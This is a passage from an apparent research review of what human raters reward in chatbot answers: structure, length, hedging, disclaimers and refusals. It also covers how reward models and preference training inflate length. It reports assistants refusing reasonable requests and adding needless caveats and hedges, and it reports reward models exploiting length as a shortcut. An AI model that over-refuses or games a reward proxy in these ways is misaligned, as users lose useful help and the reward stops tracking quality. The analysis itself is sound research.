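In 10,000 Arena votes from mid-2024, more structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait, at 0.17, just ahead of greater length at 0.16. The answers differed in structure in 7,082 pairs, or 0.71 of the total. Dividing 0.17 by 0.71 gives a kappa of about 0.24, so voters chose the more structured answer in about 62% of those pairs, close to the 60% from the sparse autoencoder. Findeis and colleagues do not hold length or model identity constant, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to formatting.

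Offensiveness shows why kappa and strength need to be kept separate. Only 70 of the 10,000 pairs differed on it, but voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of them. Its kappa of 0.74 is three times that of structure, while its strength is only 0.005. Voters had the strongest preference for offensiveness when answers differed on it, but structure decided the most votes overall.

By the same arithmetic, formatting has about the same overall weight in Arena and Community Alignment. A change in win rate is on the same scale as kappa, so we can multiply it by the share of pairs that differ. This gives about 0.09 for Arena (0.19 × 0.45) and about 0.08 for Community Alignment (0.48 × 0.16). Community Alignment annotators favour lists much more strongly when they have a choice, but they have that choice less often.

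Relevance is the less reliable of the two measures. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, they agreed 92% of the time on which answer was more structured, but only 73% of the time on whether the pair differed in structure. Gemini, the labelling model, also tended to label the more structured answer as more factually correct. This may be because those answers were more correct or because the model is biased.

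Another dataset, MultiPref, allows a cleaner comparison of raters because different groups judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rated each pair. Differences in how strongly the groups favour a feature therefore reflect their choices, not the answers they saw.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
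| More structured | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |

All three groups favour the same features. Experts favour length somewhat less than non-experts do, but the two groups barely differ on bold text. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and the model even more so, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The table is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it. Another possible explanation is that experts are better at noticing when the longer answer contains a mistake.

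Comparing MultiPref with Arena is riskier. Length's strength score is about twice as high in MultiPref as in Arena, but the score combines how much raters care about length with how often the pairs differ in length, so either or both could explain the gap.

### Raters who want the opposite

Even if structured answers win 60% of comparisons, a minority of raters could hate structure. A developer who chose one default style would then annoy a lot of people.

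Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each person, assuming that the coefficients follow a bell curve. For prose instead of lists, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Zero is a little under one standard deviation above the mean, so the curve implies that about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

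No other feature in the dataset divided annotators nearly as much. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22, shared by several features, including drafting text without an outline or template. The preference for prose also varied significantly with age, education and gender, but not with country or politics. The researchers don't report the direction of these differences, such as whether older or younger annotators like lists more.

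These differences partly carry over from one conversation to the next. When the researchers used up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to learn that person's taste for lists, they predicted the same person's later choices better, but only by about 1%.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with pairs on which raters had split. They drew these from MultiPref, which has four human ratings per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five ratings each. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

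The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and assigned causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, and format in 20% and 32%, respectively. If the samples are representative, raters split at least partly over length in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, and over format in about 8% of all pairs in each dataset. These figures are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples.

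In one of their examples of such disputes, two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words of factors to consider and the other wrote 53 words. In another dispute, about two styles of hot pot, one answer used a numbered list and the other used headings. Some disputes about format are therefore over which structure to use, not whether to use any.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed about and in 73% of the pairs where people had a clear shared preference. A developer who relied on the judge's verdicts would not learn which pairs people disagree about.

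Caoui finds that voters on Arena are even more divided. The model treats a voter's taste for a feature as a combination of an average, an adjustment for the prompt and a personal deviation that follows a bell curve. The averages and spreads in the most detailed version imply that about 74% of voters like longer answers, 59% like tables, 56% like more bold text and 53% like more headers.

These percentages are less reliable than the 18% from Community Alignment. Arena's 2025 data identify a voter only within one session, and the average session has barely more than one vote. The estimate of how much people differ therefore relies mainly on patterns across many voters, with few repeated choices by the same person. The two studies also measure different things. An annotator choosing between a list and a paragraph is judging whether to have structure at all, whereas an Arena voter may be comparing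 ten bullets with thirty, and people who like lists can still disagree about how long they should be.

### What the question asks for

Some of the variation comes from the task. Caoui used a language model to sort the Arena prompts by topic, then compared the value of each feature across topics. The gains from bold text, tables and lists were largest in information-seeking (asking for facts about a subject) and practical guidance (asking how to do something), and smaller in mathematics.

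Tables show the sharpest contrast. For a voter with average tastes, adding a table to one of two otherwise equal answers would give it a 58–60% chance of winning in information-seeking and practical guidance. The chance would be only 51–53% in coding, mathematics and casual conversation, and about 47% in writing tasks. A table is useful for comparing three phones but usually not for a wedding speech. Writing prompts vary a good deal, though, and tables help with some of them.

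Length, by contrast, helped in every topic, and writing was among the topics where it helped most. Voters who ask for a piece of writing tend to favour longer answers without favouring tables, which is a reason not to treat the house style as a single preference. Some of the preference for length may again be a preference for fuller content.

Preferences for formatting vary more between voters than between prompts. In Caoui's estimates, the taste for bold text has a standard deviation of about 0.6 between voters, but less than 0.1 between prompts on the same topic. The pattern reverses for model capabilities such as general knowledge. Voters largely agree that knowledge is valuable, and how much they value it depends more on what they asked.

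The mix of tasks also limits how far Arena's average applies elsewhere. Writing makes up 19% of the English-language Arena votes in Caoui's data, but 28% of ChatGPT conversations according to OpenAI figures the study cites. A developer who applied Arena's average preference for tables everywhere would add them to many answers where they tend to lose votes.

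## Do raters reward hedging and closing summaries?

The house style also includes caution, and people use "hedging" for several forms of it. An assistant can state uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Nouakchott"). It can refuse to take a side on a contested question such as abortion. It can add a generic disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, or close with a balanced summary ("Both options have their merits, and the best choice depends on your needs").

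The features that Movva and colleagues derived from preference pairs cover all of these except closing summaries. The table gives the main results, again for answers of equal length.

| Form of caution | Dataset | Feature | Pairs that differ on it | Change in win rate | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | 23% | −14 points | 43% |
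| Uncertainty | PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | 12% | −10 points | 45% |
| Uncertainty | Reddit | A definitive answer | 12% | +8 points | 54% |
| Taking sides | PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | 22% | −8 points | 46% |
| Taking sides | PRISM | No personal opinion on controversial topics | 20% | −14 points | 43% |
| Taking sides | Community Alignment | "It depends" instead of a firm recommendation | 12% | +1 point | 51% |
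| Disclaimers | Arena | Cautious framing with disclaimers and hypotheticals | 22% | −21 points | 40% |
| Disclaimers | PRISM | No mention of being an AI | 15% | +8 points | 54% |

### Stated uncertainty

Raters in three datasets favoured direct answers over uncertain ones. But the HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so some raters may have rejected an answer because it contained no useful information. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes could learn to avoid all uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted help.

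Caoui's demand study of Arena votes comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. A language model sorted answers into assertive ("You should do X"), neutral and tentative ("This might help"). With length, formatting and model identity held constant, tentative answers had a coefficient of −0.215 relative to neutral ones, which would give them about a 45% chance of winning against a neutral answer. Assertive answers had a coefficient of −0.048, or about a 49% chance. Voters disliked tentative wording but did not favour assertive wording. In the simplest version of the model, the assertive penalty was larger, at −0.123, but tentative answers did worst in every version.

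Arena voters seem to agree more about tentative wording than about formatting. Caoui's averages and spreads imply that about 84% of them prefer neutral wording to tentative wording, whereas only 56% like more bold text. The 84% is rough because Caoui's estimate of the spread is imprecise. The tentative category is also broad, since it includes phrases like "You could try restarting it", which may be only a polite suggestion.

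Older preference data show a similar pattern. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets for phrases of uncertainty, such as "I think" and "perhaps", and phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Phrases of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The differences are small, and the comparison does not adjust for length. Raters tend to choose longer texts, which have more room for hedges, so adjusting for length might make the penalty for hedging larger.

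### What happens when researchers change the tone

In all of these datasets, cautious answers may also have been worse answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, therefore varied the tone by giving five models hidden instructions to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they were.

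The cautious answers scored lowest for quality, while the assertive ones scored slightly higher than normal. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

The cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who preferred the recipe was not necessarily biased against caution. The instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but including them did not change their conclusions much.

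The error ratings are better evidence of bias, because the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normal ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. If raters judge accuracy partly by tone, they will penalise hedging even if they care only about accuracy. Reward models also penalise hedging, including in correct answers, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

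### Hedges can help readers and still lose votes

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to hedges. They showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the confident openings and looked up about 90% of the uncertain ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, so they seemed to trust an answer with no hedge about as much as one that expressed certainty.

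In a second version of the game, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Confident phrases always came with correct answers and uncertain phrases with wrong ones. Participants learned to use these signals and made the right decision 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions. That group made the right decision only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the AI's wording was reliable again by then. Needless hedging did less lasting damage. A third group, which saw five hedged correct answers instead, recovered to 98%.

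Someone voting between two chatbot answers usually loses nothing by trusting the wrong one. This may be why hedges do badly in votes, even though they help people who have to act on an answer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged messages from an AI that was placing puzzle pieces on instruction. Hedged messages seemed less confident and less likely to be correct, but hedging made it easier to tell correct placements from wrong ones. The researchers had used the true answers to decide where to hedge. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, in a smaller exploratory test with 42 people, the benefit was less clear. Hedges help only if they mark the answers that are likely to be wrong, and raters who can't check the answers can't tell whether they do.

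People's reactions to a hedge also depend on its wording. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people used AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the AI's answer and their willingness to act on it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on those ratings.

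When asked directly, people say they want to know how sure a chatbot is. The participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all considered this important, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. One assumed that a highly confident chatbot had already verified its answer. People may want a warning when an answer could be wrong and still, when comparing two answers, vote for the one that doesn't seem to need a warning.

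Admitting its limits may not make people trust an assistant's other answers more. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants saw refusals as less confident than made-up answers. They had no more confidence in an AI's definite answers when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

### Neutrality and disclaimers

PRISM annotators, who often raised contested subjects, penalised both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion. Movva and colleagues interpret this to mean that annotators wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. The other PRISM features only partly support that interpretation. Answers with a neutral, formal tone had a 9-point higher win rate, but answers with a neutral, informational tone and no personal opinions had an 8-point lower one. Leaving out one side's arguments made no difference. If weaker models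 refused more often, their generally worse answers may also explain part of the penalty for refusing.

On everyday questions, annotators barely reacted to "it depends". One Community Alignment annotator compared answers about the language level needed for a job, preferred the one that distinguished between types of job, and called another "too strict". In that case, the qualification was part of the information the annotator wanted.

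Disclaimers do worse, with a 21-point penalty on Arena that is larger than the 19-point gain for Markdown. Some of that penalty may reflect votes against refusals, which the regression did not control for. Refusals had a 31-point lower win rate on Arena, the largest change for any feature there, and the strongest examples were refusals of sexual or otherwise harmful requests. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference, marking answers down by 14 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests.

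In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues compared raters' overall quality scores with ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors did.

### Closing summaries

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether raters like closing summaries. Movva and colleagues could describe 160 features across their seven datasets, and none is a closing summary. Arena's style control measures a closing summary only as additional length.

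Raters may have a preference about closing summaries even though these are absent from the 160 features. A summary mostly repeats points from the answer, so it may hardly change the embeddings from which Movva and colleagues derived their features. The method also cannot detect a preference if both answers in a pair usually end with a summary.

The closest result is that HH-RLHF answers ending with a generic question, such as "Anything else?", had an 8-point higher win rate. This is weak evidence about closing summaries, which repeat the answer rather than invite the user to continue. Researchers could easily test summaries by showing some raters the full answer and others the same answer without its last paragraph.

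### Where the caution comes from

If assistants keep a habit that raters penalise, raters' taste is unlikely to be the source. More plausible sources are developers' safety rules, their guidelines for annotators, or the example answers they use in training. This reasoning does not yet extend to closing summaries, because nobody knows whether raters penalise them.

It also explains little about stated uncertainty, which assistants do not often express. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions without asking how certain they were, and at most 5% of the answers contained any phrase of certainty or uncertainty. In Caoui's Arena data, tentative answers fell from 16% to 14% between mid-2024 and mid-2025 while assertive answers rose from 42% to 48%, a slight shift in the direction that the votes favour.

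Some of the remaining hedges may come from pretraining, without developers having asked for them and despite raters disliking them. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT and Llama 2 models from different stages of training to express their certainty. The models that had not yet gone through RLHF used more phrases of uncertainty than of certainty, while the RLHF models used more phrases of certainty.

PRISM annotators penalised definitive opinions, so the votes cannot show whether an assistant that stays neutral on contested topics is following its developer's policy or raters' taste.

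Disclaimers fit the argument best. Asked about sloe gin, Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, warned that home production might be illegal and gave no recipe. When Hosking and colleagues told it to be authoritative, it began a recipe only after recommending consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Safety training seems a more likely explanation for that advice than popular taste, though a single example cannot confirm this.

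The clearest documented case of developer influence is InstructGPT. The model was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer began with the claim that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's density before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such answers arose partly because they told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may then have favoured hedged answers, which would have trained the reward model to score such answers higher.

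This supports the idea that developers' guidelines can produce hedging. But the guidelines would have worked through the raters' votes, so anyone who analysed those votes without seeing the instructions could have concluded that the contractors liked hedging. Volunteers' votes against caution on Arena therefore don't show that the paid raters whose votes trained a model also disliked it. Ouyang and colleagues did not test their suspicion by training a second model without the instruction.

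By contrast, OpenAI's more recent Model Spec discourages excessive hedging, and Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 calls for brief caveats. If a current assistant still hedges too much, its developer's general style rules are unlikely to be the cause. The cause could be safety rules for particular subjects or example answers written under older guidelines.

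## Why would a rater favour length and structure at all?

In most datasets, raters favour long and structured answers. They may find these answers more useful, since a longer answer can hold more of what the reader needs, and headers and lists make it easier to find. Raters may also take length and structure as signs of knowledge. Someone who can't tell whether an answer about tax law is correct can still see that it is long and well organised.

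Psychologists describe this second process with the lens model, which *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies to chatbot ratings. People cannot observe a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from visible features that tend to accompany it. If longer answers are usually better, a hurried rater who always picks the longer one will be right more often than not. This fails when length no longer goes with quality, for instance after a developer has trained a model to write at length because raters reward it.

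The two explanations predict different results in some tests:

| Test | If the feature is useful | If the feature is a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add words without adding content | Raters like the answer less, or no more | Raters like it and trust it more |
| Change the layout but not the words | Readers find things faster and notice more mistakes | Readers approve more but perform no better |
| Use raters who can check the answer | The preference stays | The preference weakens |

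Both can be true, even of the same rater and the same answer.

### Web readers wanted lists, but also brevity

The argument that structure helps readers predates chatbots. Nielsen and Morkes (1997), in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, tested a sample website in five writing styles. The concise version scored 58% higher on measured usability than the version in promotional language, the scannable version 47% higher and the version in neutral language 27% higher. A version with all three changes scored 124% higher. The separate gains add up to 132%, so brevity and scannable layout seem to have helped largely independently.

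Nielsen (1997) reported in *How Users Read on the Web* that 79% of the test users always scanned a new page, while only 16% read it word by word. He therefore recommended highlighted keywords, meaningful sub-headings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph. Chatbots format their answers in much the same way.

But chatbots did not adopt the other half of the advice. SIUE's *Writing for the Web*, a university guide, reproduces some of the test passages, which describe tourist attractions in Nebraska. The neutral version gives six attractions and their visitor numbers in a single sentence. The combined version, which scored highest, has one introductory line and a list of the six names, with no visitor numbers. The highest-scoring version therefore gave less information, whereas chatbots usually add words when they add bullets.

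Later data also support keeping text short. *Follow web standards*, a US government guide to plain language, cites a 2008 analysis of 45,237 page views in which people read only about 18% of the words on a page. They read a smaller share of longer pages. The guide advises writers to keep a page to 110 words or fewer if they want people to read half of it.

Chatbot users may behave similarly. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people given longer answers more often reported scanning them, while those given shorter answers more often read them in full. Only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions that the chatbot with longer answers had placed among its advice. When asked about length, though, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. They may have liked having the extra material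 available, or been impressed by text they had not read.

The web studies are only a partial guide to chatbot votes. A visitor to a tourism site wants a few facts from a page written for everyone, whereas a chatbot user has asked for the text and may want an explanation. Usability tests also measure how well people can use a page, not which of two pages they prefer. Still, some later research also found that people like brevity. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work showing that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and want more complex ones only when the subject requires them.

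### Length as a cue in persuasion and online votes

Psychologists studied length as a cue well before people rated chatbots. In a 1984 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new exam. Students who did not expect the exam to affect them agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who expected to take the exam, additional strong arguments increased agreement and additional weak ones reduced it.

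This result suggests that a rater's stake in the answer affects how they judge it. Someone who types a test question into Arena to see what the models do resembles the first group of students, while someone who needs to fix a leaking pipe that evening has more reason to notice whether the extra paragraphs help.

Length does not impress people in every situation, however. *Why Bother Me Again?* summarises a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which people imagined receiving a restaurant recommendation. A wordy recommendation made them more comfortable with their decision if they were dining with friends, but not if they were dining alone. In a second experiment, the benefit appeared only when they knew little about their companion. If length were an automatic cue, it should have raised comfort in every case. More likely, people wanted extra detail when they had more to worry about.

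Votes on question-and-answer forums also favour longer answers somewhat. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the correlation between votes and answer length in four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation was positive in all four but varied considerably and did not exceed about 0.4. People wrote these answers, mostly before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have created the preference. But a lawyer who writes four paragraphs may also know more than a passer-by who writes one line, and the correlation does not show whether voters favoured the length or the knowledge.

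### Paid raters rewarded longer summaries in 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) provides better evidence from before ChatGPT. The researchers used an early form of RLHF to train OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

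In about 70% of comparisons, the raters preferred the largest trained model's summary to the one by the post's own author. The model had learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers fitted a regression much like style control, four years before LMSYS:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + c × ln(length A / length B))

If the summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the last term disappears. With length controlled this way, the preference for the model's summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%, so the model kept about three-quarters of its lead over 50%. Length mattered more in comparisons between models. It explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF model and a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

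Like style control, this adjustment can remove quality along with bias. A summary that is ten words longer can cover more of the post, and models that scored well on coverage also tended to score well overall.

A check on news articles shows how easily a preference for content can be mistaken for a preference for length. On a scale from 1 to 7, raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the summary. Adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, so length appeared to explain about four-fifths of the gap.

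The researchers then read the 20 of 143 comparisons in which raters had preferred the three sentences by at least three points. These cases accounted for about 0.5 of the 0.69-point gap. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable. Much of what the regression attributed to length was probably a preference for complete and faithful summaries.

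Raters also preferred some shorter texts. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to compare the two versions without knowing which was the edit. Raters chose the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. The difference could be length bias, or adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than cutting a spare phrase. The largest reward model matched raters on the longer edits, scoring 89% of them above the originals, but it did so for only 66% of the shorter ones.

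Different instructions can make the preference for length disappear. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers asked raters to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect. If raters had been responding to length without noticing it, this instruction would probably not have worked so well.

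*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that length made no discernible difference in how people ranked answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. The study capped answers at 128 tokens, so even the longest were short by current standards.

The Reddit summaries were shorter still. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 18 to 36 words. At that length, a few more words can add an essential fact, so a preference for 35 words over 25 is weak evidence that people want 600 words instead of 300.

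### Longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgement

If length is a cue, it should affect people's trust even when the answer stays the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 179 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that the models got only about half to two-thirds right.

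The researchers varied the explanations in length and stated confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each participant saw a given question only once, but different participants saw the same answer with different explanations.

Participants were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after none. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it made none.

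More confidence would be justified if the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of measure.

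This is good evidence that length can mislead people about accuracy. The longer explanations contained more reasoning, but it did not help these participants. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. An expert might have used the extra detail to spot a mistake. The experiment also measured trust in a single answer, not a choice between two. A rater might trust the longer answer more and still prefer the shorter one because it is quicker to read.

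Other superficial features can have similar effects. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users of one chatbot voting site called the same text "complete" 23 percentage points less often when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. Crowd workers have also rated models highly for imitating ChatGPT's style when the models lacked its knowledge.

Ratings from PRISM, where people scored short answers from 21 models, are harder to interpret. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 of these answers, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote them. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points out of 100, while the same increase in lists and headings was worth 1.9. (Movva and colleagues found a slight preference for answers without lists in PRISM, but did not control for which model wrote them.)

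Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, whereas the number of names and figures per 100 words made almost no difference. They seem to have used length as a cue for these qualities. But a longer answer with the same density of facts contains more facts in total, so "informative" may be accurate. The median answer was only 57 words long, which left plenty of room for useful additions.

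Participants' written comments suggest that some of this preference is deliberate. At least 24% explicitly asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later ratings. The preference for length was also stronger when the prompt was longer. People who write detailed requests may need detailed replies, so this pattern fits raters finding longer answers useful better than it fits them favouring more text regardless of the request.

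### Structure can please readers without helping them check

Structure should be tested separately from length because it can help a reader without adding content. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. These included plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of subproblems solved in order. They used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some of the solutions.

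| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the inserted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The format with an explicit plan was the most popular, but participants found far fewer errors with it than with plain steps. They most often named ordered subproblems as the best format for locating errors, although that format led to the most false alarms. This fits the cue account, since people seem to have taken visible organisation as a sign that they could check the reasoning.

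The popularity result is much weaker than the one for finding errors. With 50 participants, 26% is 13 people and 22% is 11. Participants also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for willingness to rely on the reasoning, so they did not simply favour the most structured format. In the error test, each format received only 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty solutions. The experiment shows that added structure doesn't always help, but it does not isolate the effect of headers or bullets, because GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format and so length and wording changed along with the layout.

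Expert raters should have less need of cues, and in the MultiPref data they did favour length somewhat less than non-experts. But expertise does not remove the preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons from more than 736 clinicians and found that the winning answers were systematically longer.

In 5,168 of these comparisons, the clinicians also scored both answers on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. They chose the answer they considered less accurate only 2% of the time. But in another 37% they rated the two equally accurate, so they must have chosen for some other reason.

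Elhassan and colleagues then compared how well different features explained the votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59, which the researchers interpret as an influence of "surface-level" features. That label is too dismissive, because a complete answer about a drug may include the dose, interactions and warning signs, all of which matter to a patient. All the features together scored only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. The study does not report the effect of length alone.

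A rater who took length as a sign of accuracy across all the cases on this platform would have been misled. Clinicians found a serious accuracy problem in about 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. The length need not have caused the errors, because difficult cases may have led models both to write more and to make more mistakes.

### When the fuller answer wins

If length were only a misleading cue, a reward model that ignored it should lose little of value. Bu and colleagues tested this on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They trained an ordinary reward model and two that suppress length. One was trained on pairs selected so that longer answers had no overall advantage. The other, ODIN, splits its score into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part. They also trained a fourth model of their own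 design, which keeps both parts and adjusts the weight given to length based on the question.

| Reward model | Agreed with raters | Wrong when the longer answer won | Wrong when the shorter answer won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

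Suppressing length more than doubled the error rate where raters had chosen the longer answer, and reduced agreement overall. Bu and colleagues argue that length has a legitimate role that depends on the question. They expect people to want a full answer to "Explain to me like I'm five", but a direct one when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

The error rates in the last two columns cannot establish this, because the researchers sorted the pairs by which answer had won rather than by what the question required. A reward model that ignores length will almost inevitably do worse on pairs where the longer answer won, whether raters chose it for its content or its length. The fall in overall agreement doesn't settle the question either. It shows that length helps predict votes, but length would also do so if it misled raters.

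If the model that adjusts for the question predicts votes better than the ordinary model, then the preference for length varies with the question rather than being a uniform bias. The adjusted model was one point more accurate in the main test and about two points more accurate on a set of conversations from Anthropic. But it was slightly less accurate on technical questions from Stack Exchange and when the researchers repeated the main test with two other base models. These results are only weak evidence that the preference depends on the question.

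Checking answers against known facts avoids relying on raters. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a training penalty on length made a small Llama model less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. At least some of the length the penalty removed seems to have been associated with correct answers.

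## How does preference training enlarge a small preference?

The votes used to train an assistant may favour length only slightly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) measured the texts in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. These counts seem to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both texts in a pair. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) counted only the final answers and found averages of 79.6 and 75.7 tokens, a difference of about 5%. By either count, the chosen answer is about three words longer on average.

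Yet when Park and colleagues trained a small model on these pairs, its answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Such growth can happen if a reward model relies on length more than the raters did. Even if the reward model reproduces the raters' votes exactly, preference training can push an assistant a long way towards whatever earns a higher reward.

### How a reward model learns to count words

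A reward model learns to predict raters' votes from the text of the answers. This is hard for many pairs because the answers are about equally good or the rater's reason applied only to that question. Length is easy to detect in any answer, and predicting a vote for the longer answer works slightly better than chance.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this shortcut in three datasets, using Llama-7B, a small early open model. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, with upvotes used as preferences. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a model, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The other answer was labeled as preferred without any human vote.

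| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

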